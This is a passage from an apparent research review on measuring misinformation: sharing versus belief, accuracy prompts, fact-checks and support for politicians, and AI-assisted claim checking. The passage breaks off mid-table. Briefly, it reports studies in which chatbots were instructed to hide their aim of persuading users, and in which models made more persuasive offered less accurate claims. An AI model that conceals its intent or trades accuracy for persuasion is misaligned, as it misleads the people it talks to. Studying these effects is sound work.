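Even if inattention explains half of false sharing, we can't conclude that inattentive sharers disbelieve what they share. Pennycook and colleagues leave open whether these people have no belief about the headline or assume it is true until something makes them think. In the second case, sharing does reveal a kind of belief, but many people would give it up as soon as someone asked about it.

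Preferences also deserve more weight than 15.8 percent suggests when the content is strongly partisan. In three experiments in *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing*, participants saw true news about abortion, gun control, and racial and gender equality. Extreme views and a tendency to see these issues in moral terms increased people's preference for sharing news that suited their side. Because all the political news was true, differences in veracity can't explain that preference. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* identifies another motive, the wish to connect with people who share one's politics. Sharing political news may therefore be a better sign of which side someone supports than of whether they believe the news.

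### Asking about both in one survey

It is hard to measure whether people believe what they share by asking them about both, because asking about one changes the answers about the other. Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*, using 3,157 Americans and headlines about politics and COVID-19. Some participants only judged each headline's accuracy, while others also said whether they would share it.

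According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, participants were 35 percent worse at telling true headlines from false ones if they were asked about sharing first, and 18 percent worse if they were asked about it right after judging accuracy. If people who judge only accuracy have a difference score of 0.40, these reductions would lower it to 0.26 and 0.33.

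The likely explanations are that people adjust their accuracy judgements to match what they have said they would share, or that thinking about sharing distracts them and makes their judgements less careful. Reyna (2023), in *Social media*, a commentary on the experiment, says the results support distraction. Participants who considered sharing rated true headlines as less accurate and false ones as more accurate, which brought the two sets of ratings closer together. Reyna also points out that people did better with the same headlines when they only had to judge accuracy, so their underlying ability had not changed.

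Neither order of questions therefore solves the problem. Asking about sharing first makes the survey underestimate how well people can judge accuracy, while asking about accuracy first reminds them to consider it, which is why Mosleh and colleagues excluded data collected in that order. Even when the accuracy question comes first, the sharing question still affects accuracy judgements, though less, probably because participants judge each new headline right after considering whether to share the previous one.

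Asking both questions about every headline therefore tends to make the accuracy–sharing gap look smaller than it is. *Accuracy and social motivations*, the study of payment for correct answers, used this design. Its comparisons between paid and unpaid participants are still informative because both groups answered the same questions, but its raw scores aren't directly comparable with those from surveys that covered only accuracy.

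Asking each participant only one of the questions avoids the problem, but the researcher then learns only how many people would believe a headline and how many would share it, not whether they are the same people. To find that out, the researcher could ask the sharing questions in one session and the accuracy questions about the same headlines some days later, although participants might remember their earlier answers. Comparing their accuracy answers with those of another group that was asked only about accuracy would show how much the first session affected the second.

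### Do reminders change what people share?

*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* pools 20 experiments with 26,863 US participants. The experiments scored willingness to share from 0 to 1.

| Headlines | Average without a prompt | Average with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| False | 0.341 | 0.309 |

In the pooled analysis, prompts raised sharing discernment by 0.038 from a base of 0.053. This is an increase of 72 percent, but only because the base is so small. In absolute terms, people remained almost as willing to share false headlines as true ones. The gain came mainly from a 10 percent fall in willingness to share false headlines, while the change for true headlines was not significant. (The averages in the table give slightly different totals because the analysis estimates the baseline and the effects separately.)

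A prompt to rate one headline at the start raised sharing discernment by 0.034, and combining this with further ratings or other reminders raised it by 0.054. Some prompts also included brief tips on spotting false news, which may teach people something as well as direct their attention. The effect was somewhat larger for the first four headlines after the prompt, but it lasted for the rest of the session.

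About a third of participants in the eight experiments with attention checks failed most of the checks, and the prompts had no detectable effect on this group, perhaps because people have to notice a prompt for it to work. Survey results may therefore be a poor guide to effects on social media, where someone scrolling through a feed may pay even less attention than a careless survey participant. The researchers measured attention after giving the prompt, so the comparison between attentive and inattentive people isn't fully reliable.

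The pooled experiments all come from one research group. They include the group's unpublished studies, which reduces the risk that the average reflects only successful experiments, but independent tests are still valuable. Capraro and Celadin (2022), in *I Think This News Is Accurate*, tested a stronger intervention than a single reminder at the start. They changed the answer for sharing a headline so that choosing it also meant endorsing the words "I think this news is accurate".

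In their first experiment, with 550 US participants, this lowered willingness to share false news by 7.7 percentage points and raised willingness to share true news by 16.3 points. In the second, participants scrolled through a simulated feed with separate buttons for liking and sharing. Sharing of false news fell by 8.9 points and sharing of true news rose by 6.7 points, but the number of likes didn't change significantly. In a third experiment, a button that prompted people to consider whether the news was accurate reduced false sharing without increasing true sharing.

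These results suggest that sharing would be a better sign of belief if people stated their belief when they shared, which an ordinary share button doesn't require. People may also share true news more readily with the new button because it lets them vouch for a story, so the experiments changed what sharing means as well as drawing attention to accuracy.

### Tests on real platforms

Mosleh and colleagues found that the headlines people say they would share in surveys predict which headlines spread on Twitter. An increase of 17 to 20 percentage points in the proportion of survey participants willing to share a headline was associated with about ten times as many shares on Twitter. Participants were more willing to share true headlines than false ones, and true headlines were also shared more on Twitter.

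But the survey participants and the Twitter users were different people, so Mosleh and colleagues couldn't check whether those who said they would share a headline actually shared it. In one of the two surveys, the instructions also mentioned that Snopes had checked most of the headlines, which may have acted as an accuracy prompt.

Pennycook and colleagues tested an accuracy prompt on Twitter with 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. Accounts with names such as "CookingBot" sent them private messages asking how accurate a single non-political headline was. Each user received the message on a randomly chosen day, so the researchers could compare people who had just received it with those who had not yet.

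Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sites that users linked to rose by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was a 2.1 percent increase when counting days on which users shared no news, or an estimated 4.8 percent on days when they would have shared some. The message affected simple retweets but not posts to which users had added their own words, which fits the idea that the message works mainly when people share without much thought.

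The analysis was difficult because users posted links to the rated sites on only 47 percent of days. The researchers had planned to leave out the other days, but realised that this could bias the results if the message affected whether people posted at all. They instead reported 192 alternative analyses, 82 percent of which showed a significant improvement. These analyses use the same data and share many assumptions, so they aren't independent. The ratings also apply to websites rather than individual stories, so switching from sharing a true Breitbart article to sharing a mistaken *New York Times* one would count as an improvement.

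*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, by Lin, Garro and colleagues, reports much larger trials of advertisements that reminded people about accuracy. The Facebook trial covered more than 33 million users. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the ads reduced the probability of sharing misinformation by 2.6 percent in the hour after they received an ad. On Twitter, users received three ads a day for more than a week, and the probability of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7 to 6.3 percent among active users who had shared misinformation before.

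Such effects are small, but cheap advertisements can reach millions of people. We can't tell from the one-hour result how long the effect of a single reminder lasts. Pennycook and Rand see little reason to expect it to last long, since attention shifts easily, and people may learn to ignore reminders they see every day. They also note that nearly all the early research was on Americans, although initial results from other countries were encouraging.

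*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* describes two more recent preregistered field trials, run as advertising campaigns on X (formerly Twitter) and aimed at 967,640 users. Some users received an inoculation video about emotional manipulation and others a control video. The inoculation video produced no meaningful change in what users posted or shared. However, the way X matched ads to users added a great deal of noise to the data, so this result doesn't show that the video is ineffective. Nor does it show that accuracy prompts fail, since they are a different intervention.

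In the trials on X, researchers could get significant effects in opposite directions depending on the statistical method and on whether they looked at the first hour, six hours or 24 hours. Anyone running a field trial of accuracy prompts should therefore choose the time window before seeing the results. A short window can be reasonable, since a reminder may wear off quickly, but choosing it afterwards makes researchers more likely to mistake noise for an effect.

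### Sharing without reading

Sundar changed his mind about sharing after he and his colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) found that people had shared about 75 percent of forwarded links without clicking on them first. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* gives a total of about 80 billion such shares over the four years.

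These people may still have believed the headlines, or read the articles elsewhere. But most shares aren't evidence that someone opened the link and found the article convincing. Sharing without clicking was more common for politically extreme content and content that matched users' own politics, and partisans did it more than politically neutral users.

The study also looked at 2,969 false links. Conservatives accounted for 77 percent of the shares without clicks and liberals for 14 percent. But between 76 and 82 percent of the false links came from conservative news sites, and conservatives would be more likely to share those links whether or not they read them first. The difference therefore doesn't show that conservatives are more careless about opening links.

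Outrage may be one reason people share without reading. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, classifying links by the reliability of their source. On Facebook, links to unreliable sites attracted more "Angry" reactions. On Twitter, the odds that a reply contained outrage were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high, depending on the dataset, when the tweet linked to an unreliable site rather than a reliable one. One pair of datasets contained reliable and unreliable links posted by the same users, so differences in who posted the links can't fully explain the pattern.

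Facebook links with more angry reactions also had more shares, including more shares without clicks. Widely seen posts collect more of every kind of response, but angry reactions still predicted sharing after the researchers accounted for audience size. Other emotional reactions also predicted sharing without clicking, so the pattern may apply to emotional content in general.

McLoughlin and colleagues then ran two experiments with headlines that fact-checkers had individually rated true or false. In one, 730 people said how likely they were to share the headlines. They were more willing to share those that provoked more outrage, but veracity had no significant effect. In the other, 745 people rated the true headlines as clearly more accurate than the false ones, so the accuracy–sharing gap appeared again with a different team and different headlines.

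The researchers argue that accuracy reminders may not work well for outrageous content, because people share it to express a moral position or loyalty to a group. Someone caught sharing a falsehood can always say that it would be outrageous if it were true. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, however, found that prompts worked best for sets of headlines where people's sharing was least discerning to begin with, and suggests that emotional or moral content may be especially distracting. If so, reminders should be particularly useful for outrageous headlines.

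Neither study settles this. McLoughlin and colleagues found no significant effect of outrage on people's ability to judge accuracy, but their estimate was very imprecise (0.15, with a confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.68). For comparison, the overall gap between ratings of true and false headlines was 0.65. They also didn't test an accuracy prompt. An experiment could randomly assign people to see a prompt or not, then compare its effect on equally plausible headlines that do and don't provoke outrage.

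### What a click reveals

A click is an even weaker sign of belief than a share, since the person doesn't have to put their name to anything. Consider the headline about migrants with suicide vests. People might click on it for several reasons apart from believing it:

- **Curiosity:** they want to know what happened, or what the headline left out.
- **Outrage:** they are angry at the migrants, or at the website for publishing the story.
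- **Entertainment:** they find the story absurd and expect the article to be funny.
- **Disbelief:** they suspect it is false and want to check the evidence.
- **Ranking:** an algorithm has shown it to them because other people reacted to it.
- **Position:** it is at the top of the page, where they are more likely to see it.

The number of clicks a headline gets is the number of people who see it multiplied by the share of them who click. If 100,000 people see one headline and 1 percent click, it gets 1,000 clicks. If 10,000 people see another and 5 percent click, it gets only 500, although the people who saw it were five times as likely to open it. Researchers who have only click totals can't tell whether a headline got more clicks because it was more appealing or because it was placed where more people saw it.

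The Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024) notes that ranking algorithms may promote an article that provokes outrage, even when users are angry because it contains misinformation. A reader who comments that a story is false may therefore help it reach other people, whose clicks would then look like further evidence of belief.

Dividing clicks by views adjusts for a headline's placement but not for readers' reasons for clicking. Suppose 20 percent of the people who see a false headline believe it. If 6 percent of believers and 4 percent of the others click, then 1,000 views produce 12 clicks from believers and 32 from everyone else. Believers are more likely to click, but they account for only 27 percent of the clicks. They would have to click at four times the rate of everyone else to account for half.

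Clicks and shares also conflict as signs of belief. Most people who forwarded links on Facebook hadn't clicked on them, so they would count as believers if sharing shows belief but not if clicking does. In the simulated feed in Capraro and Celadin's study, the new share button changed what people shared but not what they liked, which is another reason not to treat all engagement alike.

Researchers have much less direct evidence about clicking than about sharing. Hardly any of the studies that Murphy and colleagues reviewed recorded online behaviour other than sharing. A direct test would record whether people click on a headline in a realistic feed, then ask a random sample of both clickers and non-clickers whether they believe it. The researcher would have to ask before anyone opened the article, which might change their minds, and compare the results with a group that had no feed to browse.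 Until researchers do this for a range of stories, they have little basis for estimating from clicks how many people believe a story.

### When engagement is the right outcome

Engagement matters even when it is weak evidence of what the person engaging believes. If someone shares a false story as a joke with 300 followers and a tenth of them believe it, that person has misled 30 people without believing the story. Seeing a false claim can also make it seem more plausible later. A platform that wants to limit this harm needs to know how many people see a story, which surveys of belief can't measure. For example, Allen and colleagues needed view counts to estimate the effect of vaccine stories on Facebook.

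Small changes in sharing can have larger effects on spread because each share may lead to others. Suppose each share of a false story leads to 0.8 further shares on average. One initial share then produces a total of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 shares

If a prompt reduces everyone's sharing by 10 percent, there are 0.9 initial shares instead of 1, and each leads to 0.72 others instead of 0.8. The total falls from 5 to 0.9/(1 − 0.72) = 3.2, a reduction of 36 percent. A 2.6 percent reduction at each step would lower the total by about 12 percent. Real networks are more complicated, and a brief reminder won't reach everyone at the right moment. But Pennycook and colleagues also found in simulations that networks can substantially amplify an intervention's effects.

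The appropriate outcome depends on the question:

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| How many people encountered a false story? | Views, including repeated views where possible |
| Does a new share button limit the spread of false stories? | Shares of both true and false stories, per view |
| How many people believe a story? | Accuracy judgements from people who have seen it |
| Did a lesson make people better at telling true from false? | Discernment in accuracy judgements |
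| Do the people who share a story believe it? | Shares and accuracy judgements from the same people, collected separately |

An accuracy prompt can succeed on the second question without changing the answer to the fourth. It gives people no new information about which stories are true, so it can only help them use knowledge they already have. Pennycook and Rand warn in their pooled analysis that prompts won't improve sharing if people can't tell the true stories from the false ones. For the same reason, better sharing discernment isn't evidence that people have become better at judging news.

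Researchers who study spread should still include true stories, as Guay and colleagues recommend. A platform could halve the sharing of false news by making its share button hard to find, but that would probably halve the sharing of true news too. A platform that cares about the total amount of false content people see also needs to measure the sharing of false stories separately, because sharing discernment can rise while the sharing of false stories stays the same or increases.

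## Attitudes and behaviour as signs of accurate belief

Many studies of misinformation measure attitudes, which are neither true nor false. Suppose a woman's support for hiring more police rises from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale. She may have read accurate figures showing that extra officers reduced burglaries, read a false report that burglaries had doubled, or heard that her party's leader now favours the idea. Her rating is 60 in each case, so a researcher who wants to know whether she is better informed has to ask her about burglaries.

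The same arguments can also change attitudes by different amounts. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who received no information about the chatbot. It rose by only 6.3 points in another group, who first saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim of persuading them. The chatbot worked the same way for both groups and had no information about who had seen the instructions. The smaller shift in the second group therefore reflects their wariness rather than a difference in how much truth they heard.

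### Correcting a politician's claims

In his speech accepting the Republican nomination in 2016, Donald Trump described a country with rising crime, although violent crime had fallen a great deal since the early 1990s. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, tested how a fact-check affected people's beliefs about crime and their support for Trump. They surveyed 1,203 people through the polling firm Morning Consult and 2,983 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned participants to read one of five things:

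- an article about birdwatching
- a news article about Trump's claims
- the same article with FBI figures showing that crime had fallen
- the article and figures, followed by a statement from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the figures
- all of this, plus Manafort's suggestion that nobody should trust the FBI

Participants then rated how crime had changed on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a greater increase. In the Morning Consult sample, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 after reading his claims alone and 3.31 when the article included the FBI figures. With Manafort's two replies, the averages were 3.62 and 3.65, so his attacks undid less than half of the correction. Even 3.31 is above the middle of the scale, which suggests that many supporters still didn't accept that crime had fallen.

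The fact-check had much less effect on how Trump's supporters felt about him. The table compares supporters who read the fact-check with those who read only his claims.

| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Morning Consult | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that crime had risen | −0.86 | −0.97 |
| Favourability towards Trump | −0.10 | −0.21 |

Neither change in favourability was statistically significant, but both estimates were imprecise. Combining the two samples, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an average change of about −0.16 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.35 to 0.03). The fact-check clearly changed beliefs far more than it changed support, but it may have reduced support a little.

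In a second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues asked people to watch the first presidential debate and surveyed them as soon as it ended. A random half read a correction of Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Among his supporters, those who read the correction believed less strongly that unemployment had risen in those states, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Five days later, they were less likely to say that he had won the debate, but their favourability ratings and voting intentions had not changed significantly.

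In November 2015, when Trump was one of 14 candidates for the Republican nomination, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues tested corrections of his claims (*Processing political misinformation*, 2017). The 1,776 participants rated their belief in four true statements by Trump and four false ones, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. They then read an explanation of whether each statement was true and rated it again, either immediately or a week later. Some participants saw the statements attributed to Trump, while others saw them without a name. If exposing his falsehoods had damaged him, his support should have fallen more among participants who knew he had made them.

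Trump's supporters came to believe his false statements less and his true ones more, although part of this improvement had faded after a week. But knowing that the statements were his made no difference to how voting intentions changed, and the supporters whose beliefs changed most did not turn against him more than the others did.

### Why support survives

A simple model helps to explain why a correction might not reduce support. Suppose a voter rates a candidate on several considerations, such as immigration, the economy and honesty, and gives each a weight according to how much it matters to her:

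support = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

Each *e* is her rating of the candidate on one consideration, from −10 to 10, and the weights, *w*, add up to 1. If honesty has a weight of 0.1 and a fact-check lowers her honesty rating by 2 points, her support falls by only 0.2 points. She has understood and accepted the correction, but she has other reasons for her vote.

A fact-check may also leave the honesty rating unchanged. Reason, a US magazine, quotes a caveat from Nyhan and colleagues that Trump was already notorious for exaggeration, which may have prepared his supporters to rationalise their support. In addition, Swire and colleagues showed people equal numbers of true and false statements. Suppose a voter thinks half of what a politician says is true, about as firmly as if she had checked 20 statements and found 10 true. If she then learns that 4 of 8 more are true, her estimate stays at 14/28,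 or 50 percent. If she learns that only 1 of 5 is true, it falls to 11/25, or 44 percent.

Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018), in *Does truth matter to voters?*, tested how the balance of true and false statements affected 370 Australians' support for a politician. Each participant saw statements by either Bill Shorten, then the Labor leader, or Malcolm Turnbull, then the Liberal prime minister. Some saw four false statements and four true ones, while others saw four false and one true. Explanations of whether the statements were true corrected people's beliefs in both groups. Support did not change significantly among participants who saw equal numbers of true and false statements, but it fell among those who saw mostly false ones, even when the politician was from their preferred party.

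Aird and colleagues measured support by combining voting intentions, feelings and how accurate people thought the politician was. The accuracy rating is a belief about honesty, so it could have lowered the combined score even if people liked the politician as much as before. But feelings also fell on their own, from 0.48 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an American follow-up with statements by Trump and Bernie Sanders, they fell only from 0.45 to 0.43. Aird and colleagues suggest that politics is more polarised in the United States, and that Americans' feelings towards politicians they opposed were already near the bottom of the scale. The Australians gave their ratings immediately after reading the fact-checks, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

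People can also accept a fact but interpret it in a way that protects their side. Nyhan and colleagues looked for this by asking participants to explain the trend in crime. They found no evidence that Trump supporters who accepted that crime had fallen were, for example, crediting tougher policing. But these supporters rated the article as less fair when it contained the fact-check, and their average rating of the accuracy of federal crime statistics fell from 3.0 to 2.7 on a four-point scale. Oddly, they trusted the statistics less while moving their own answers towards them. Some may have repeated the figures they had just read without believing them, in which case the correction changed their beliefs less than their answers changed.

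### Corrections that draw attention to an issue

A correction can even help a politician when the facts in it count against her. For *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* (2018), Barrera, Guriev and colleagues surveyed 2,480 voters in five French regions where the far right was strong, a month before the first round of the 2017 presidential election. They randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read misleading statements about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, such as her claim that 95 percent of people who settle in France don't work. According to official statistics, about 45 percent of immigrants were working, compared with 51 percent of everyone else. A second group read official figures, a third read both Le Pen's statements and the official figures, and a control group read nothing.

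| Text | Factual beliefs | Intention to vote for Le Pen, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Le Pen's statements | Further from the truth | 5 points higher |
| Her statements and official figures | Closer to the truth | 5 points higher |
| Official figures only | Closer to the truth | No significant difference |

The official figures corrected people's beliefs but didn't undo the effect of Le Pen's statements on voting intentions. Barrera and colleagues suggest that any information about immigration, even if accurate, draws attention to the issue on which she campaigned. In the model above, this would increase the weight on immigration. Suppose a voter rates Le Pen at 6 on immigration, with a weight of 0.2, and at −1 on everything else, with a weight of 0.8. Her support is

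0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4

If the official figures lower the immigration rating to 5 but double its weight, her support becomes

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.4

She is better informed and more likely to vote for Le Pen.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Voters who read the figures alone were slightly more inclined to support Le Pen than the control group was, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The clearer result comes from comparing people who reported similar beliefs after reading different texts. That comparison can mislead because the texts had changed those beliefs, so people who ended up with the same beliefs may have differed in other ways. The 2018 working paper describes attention as the main channel, but the published version (Barrera and colleagues, 2020) says only that it can explain at least part of the effect.

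Le Pen's reasoning may also have persuaded people independently of her numbers. She used the misleading claims to argue that refugees come to France for money rather than safety. Voters who read only her statements were 13 percentage points more likely than the control group to agree with this conclusion, and those who also read the official figures were still 7 points more likely. The figures removed only about half of her effect, even though they corrected the facts behind her argument.

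### Persuasion by less accurate arguments

Le Pen's statements on their own increased her support while making voters' factual beliefs less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied the relation between persuasion and accuracy on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

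The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions, which included telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, and providing facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts moved attitudes most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 with the other instructions. On average, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

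The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, using language models and professional fact-checkers. They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A model that has to produce a lot of evidence may run out of good evidence and start supplying bad evidence.

According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of claims also helps predict which people are most persuasive, and it accounts for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because instructions to use facts could also change a model's tone or make it sound more expert.

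A less accurate argument can still teach people more truths. Suppose a chatbot makes 10 claims to one listener, of which 8 (80 percent) are true, and 25 claims to another, of which 15 (60 percent) are true. If both listeners believe everything, the second gains 7 more true beliefs than the first, but also 8 more false ones. Whether she is better informed depends on how we weigh true beliefs against false ones, and the change in her attitude doesn't help us decide.

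Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of what the models claimed, not of what people believed afterwards. Their results therefore show that a successful argument may be an inaccurate one, but not that the conversations made people worse at judging claims. To find that out, researchers could ask participants about the claims they had just heard, along with other claims on the same subject. It would be worth testing, because the attitude changes lasted: after a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained. (Chatbots can also help people judge claims, which is a separate question.)

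### From belief to behaviour

In *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, Adams, Osman and colleagues (2023) examined 149 articles on misinformation. They found that many articles argue that misinformation must cause harmful behaviour because experiments show that false claims change beliefs, and beliefs influence behaviour. Adams and colleagues call this an oversimplification and consider the direct evidence weak. Researchers most often point to health behaviour, citing studies such as Greene and Murphy (2021) and Loomba and colleagues (2021), but many studies in this area record what people say they do or intend to do.

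Evidence on intentions is mixed. De Saint Laurent and colleagues found that repeating false headlines had no clear effect on vaccination intentions in their experiment, but Allen, Watts and Rand found that some vaccine headlines lowered these intentions. Actions may also change less than intentions. Barrera and colleagues note that studies generally find larger effects on voting intentions than on actual voting.

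False claims can change behaviour in the right circumstances. In 2013, a tweet from the Associated Press's account claimed that an explosion had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 140 points in six minutes, according to reports that Adams and colleagues cite. Traders had a lot to lose if the news was true, and they could act immediately. By contrast, someone who reads a false claim about vaccines may not have to decide anything for months, and by then her doctor, employer and family may influence her decision more than the claim does.

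The question a researcher asks can also make beliefs seem more or less important. Adams and colleagues cite the psychologist Icek Ajzen's principle of compatibility, which requires researchers to specify the action, its target, the context and the time. Someone's belief that vaccines are generally safe may poorly predict whether she will get a flu vaccine at her local pharmacy this month. Her view of that visit should be a better predictor.

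Even when a belief does influence behaviour, the effect on behaviour may be much smaller than the effect on the belief. Suppose 60 percent of people who believe a false claim about a vaccine get vaccinated, compared with 80 percent of people who don't. A lesson reduces the share who believe it from 20 to 10 percent. If the claim is the only reason for the difference in vaccination, the vaccination rate rises from

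0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76 percent

to

0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 80 = 78 percent

A 10-point change in belief has produced a 2-point change in behaviour. If half of the difference is due to an earlier distrust of doctors, which leads people both to believe the claim and to avoid vaccines, the gain is only 1 point. We can't tell which figure is right from a correlation between belief and vaccination.

Small changes in behaviour are also hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result, a trial of this lesson would need about 200 people per group if it measured the change in belief, and about 7,000 if it measured the 2-point rise in vaccination.

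People may also keep using a claim after they have stopped believing it. Aird and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read a fictional report about a robbery, which first stated that the police suspected Aboriginal Australians and later withdrew this. Most participants remembered the correction, but when asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some answered that the robbers were speaking an Aboriginal language. *Would I lie to you?*, a study of political misinformation, notes that corrected claims often influence answers to indirect questions like this more than direct ratings of belief. A person could therefore do well on a discernment test while a falsehood still affects her reasoning.

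### Eighty experiments on media literacy

*Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 experiments published through 2022. It concluded that whether an intervention worked depended more on which outcome researchers measured than on the intervention's features. The table shows how many tests found a statistically significant benefit.

| Outcome | Tests with a benefit | Share |
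|---|---|---|
| Telling true information from false | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| Judging false information | 40 of 51 | 78% |
| Less willingness to like, share or comment on false information | 13 of 17 | 76% |
| Beliefs about the topic | 10 of 24 | 42% |
| Intentions, for example to get vaccinated | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Attitudes towards the topic | 4 of 13 | 31% |
| Judging true information | 2 of 19 | 11% |
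| Behaviour | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Interventions helped people more with judging false information than with judging true information. In 10 of the 19 tests on true information, they made people's judgments worse. The only test of behaviour measured which video people wanted to watch next.

The type of intervention made less difference. For judging false information, the success rate was 88 percent for games and other active forms of inoculation, 83 percent for general media literacy lessons and 67 percent for passive inoculation, in which people only read or watch a message. But researchers didn't test every type on every outcome, and 11 of the 13 tests of attitudes used passive inoculation, the least successful of these three types for judging false information. Passive inoculation succeeded in 8 of 12 tests of judging false information and 4 of 11 tests of attitudes. This gap is smaller than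 the one across all types, and with so few tests it could be due to chance.

Counting significant results also favours outcomes that are easy to change. The median experiment in the review had 517 participants and the median number of conditions was three, which suggests about 170 people per group. If researchers tested the vaccine lesson described above with groups of that size, they would detect the change in belief about three times in four, but the change in vaccination only about one time in fourteen. A reviewer who counted the significant results of many such experiments would conclude that the lesson improved beliefs but usually failed to change behaviour, even though it changed both in every experiment.

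The table therefore shows that researchers can't assume better judgement affects attitudes or behaviour, but it doesn't rule out an effect. A review that combined effect sizes, instead of counting significant results, could distinguish small benefits from none.

### The case for measuring conduct

Some researchers think discernment is the wrong focus. Most of the harm people fear from misinformation comes from what others do because of it, such as refusing a vaccine, electing a dishonest politician or attacking a minority. Aird and colleagues give an extreme example in which fact-checkers convince every citizen that everything a politician said was false, but people still like him and he wins the election. The fact-checks would arguably have had limited value, even though everyone would have scored perfectly on a test of his claims. Droog and colleagues similarly argue that effects on attitudes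 and behaviour often matter more to society than belief in any one false story.

Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, consider it "likely insufficient" to judge interventions mainly by questionnaires, partly because an intervention can improve one outcome and worsen another. For example, Democrats who became better at recognising Republican misinformation might come to think less of Republicans, which would increase polarisation. Tay and colleagues also imagine a news source that is accurate 90 percent of the time but spreads falsehoods about a minority in the other 10 percent. A campaign that increased trust in this source could give people more true beliefs overall but lead to discrimination and violence. A difference score based on a mixed set of headlines would not reveal this danger, because it gives a falsehood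 that incites violence the same weight as one about a celebrity.

A rise in discernment doesn't prove that an intervention has reduced harm, but that isn't a strong reason to measure behaviour instead, because behaviour doesn't show whether people are well informed. Someone might get vaccinated because of a false rumour that the government will fine anyone who refuses. A researcher who recorded only vaccinations would count the rumour as a success, and a health agency that relied on such rumours could lose people's trust when they discovered the truth.

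Unchanged behaviour isn't always a failure either. A voter who accepts that crime has fallen but still prefers Trump because of his tax policy hasn't made a factual mistake. Fact-checking has worked for her if its aim is to let people choose with accurate information, but not if its aim is to penalise politicians for lying.

Measuring discernment alone can therefore be enough when the question is whether people judge claims well, as in a school course on evaluating news. When researchers or funders promise more vaccinations or less violence, they need to measure those outcomes too. To evaluate a lesson about vaccine claims, for example, researchers could randomly assign many thousands of people to the lesson or a control group, test a sample of them on true and false claims, and compare vaccination records for everyone in both groups several months later.

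## Judging claims with an AI assistant and without it

People can consult a chatbot while they read a new headline, whereas a lesson on misinformation is over by then. This makes three outcomes easy to confuse. Corrected belief is how accurate people's views of a particular claim are after they discuss it with the chatbot. Assisted accuracy is how well they judge claims while they can use the chatbot. Unaided discernment is how well they later judge new claims without it.

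Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to check news for a month. At the start and end of the month, she judges 10 true and 10 false claims with its help, and another 20 without it.

| Outcome | Start of the month | End of the month |
|---|---|---|
| Her confidence in one false claim that she discussed | 80% | 20% |
| Difference score with the chatbot | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Difference score alone, on new claims | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

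Her corrected belief and her assisted accuracy have both improved, but without the assistant she now misjudges 8 claims in 20 instead of 6. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, argues that most evaluations test people only while they are using AI and would miss this decline. He asks researchers to test people after a delay, without AI, and on claims they haven't seen, since otherwise they may remember the answers.

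### A month of conversations

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people judged news with and without AI help. The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, participants first worked alone, judging four headlines with pictures, two real and two fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

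The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, searched Google and tried to persuade participants of the right answer. The researchers first tested it on 55 pairs from a collection of real and AI-generated news and dropped the six pairs it got wrong, so participants had an unusually reliable assistant. When participants' first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81 percent of conversations.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
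|---|---|
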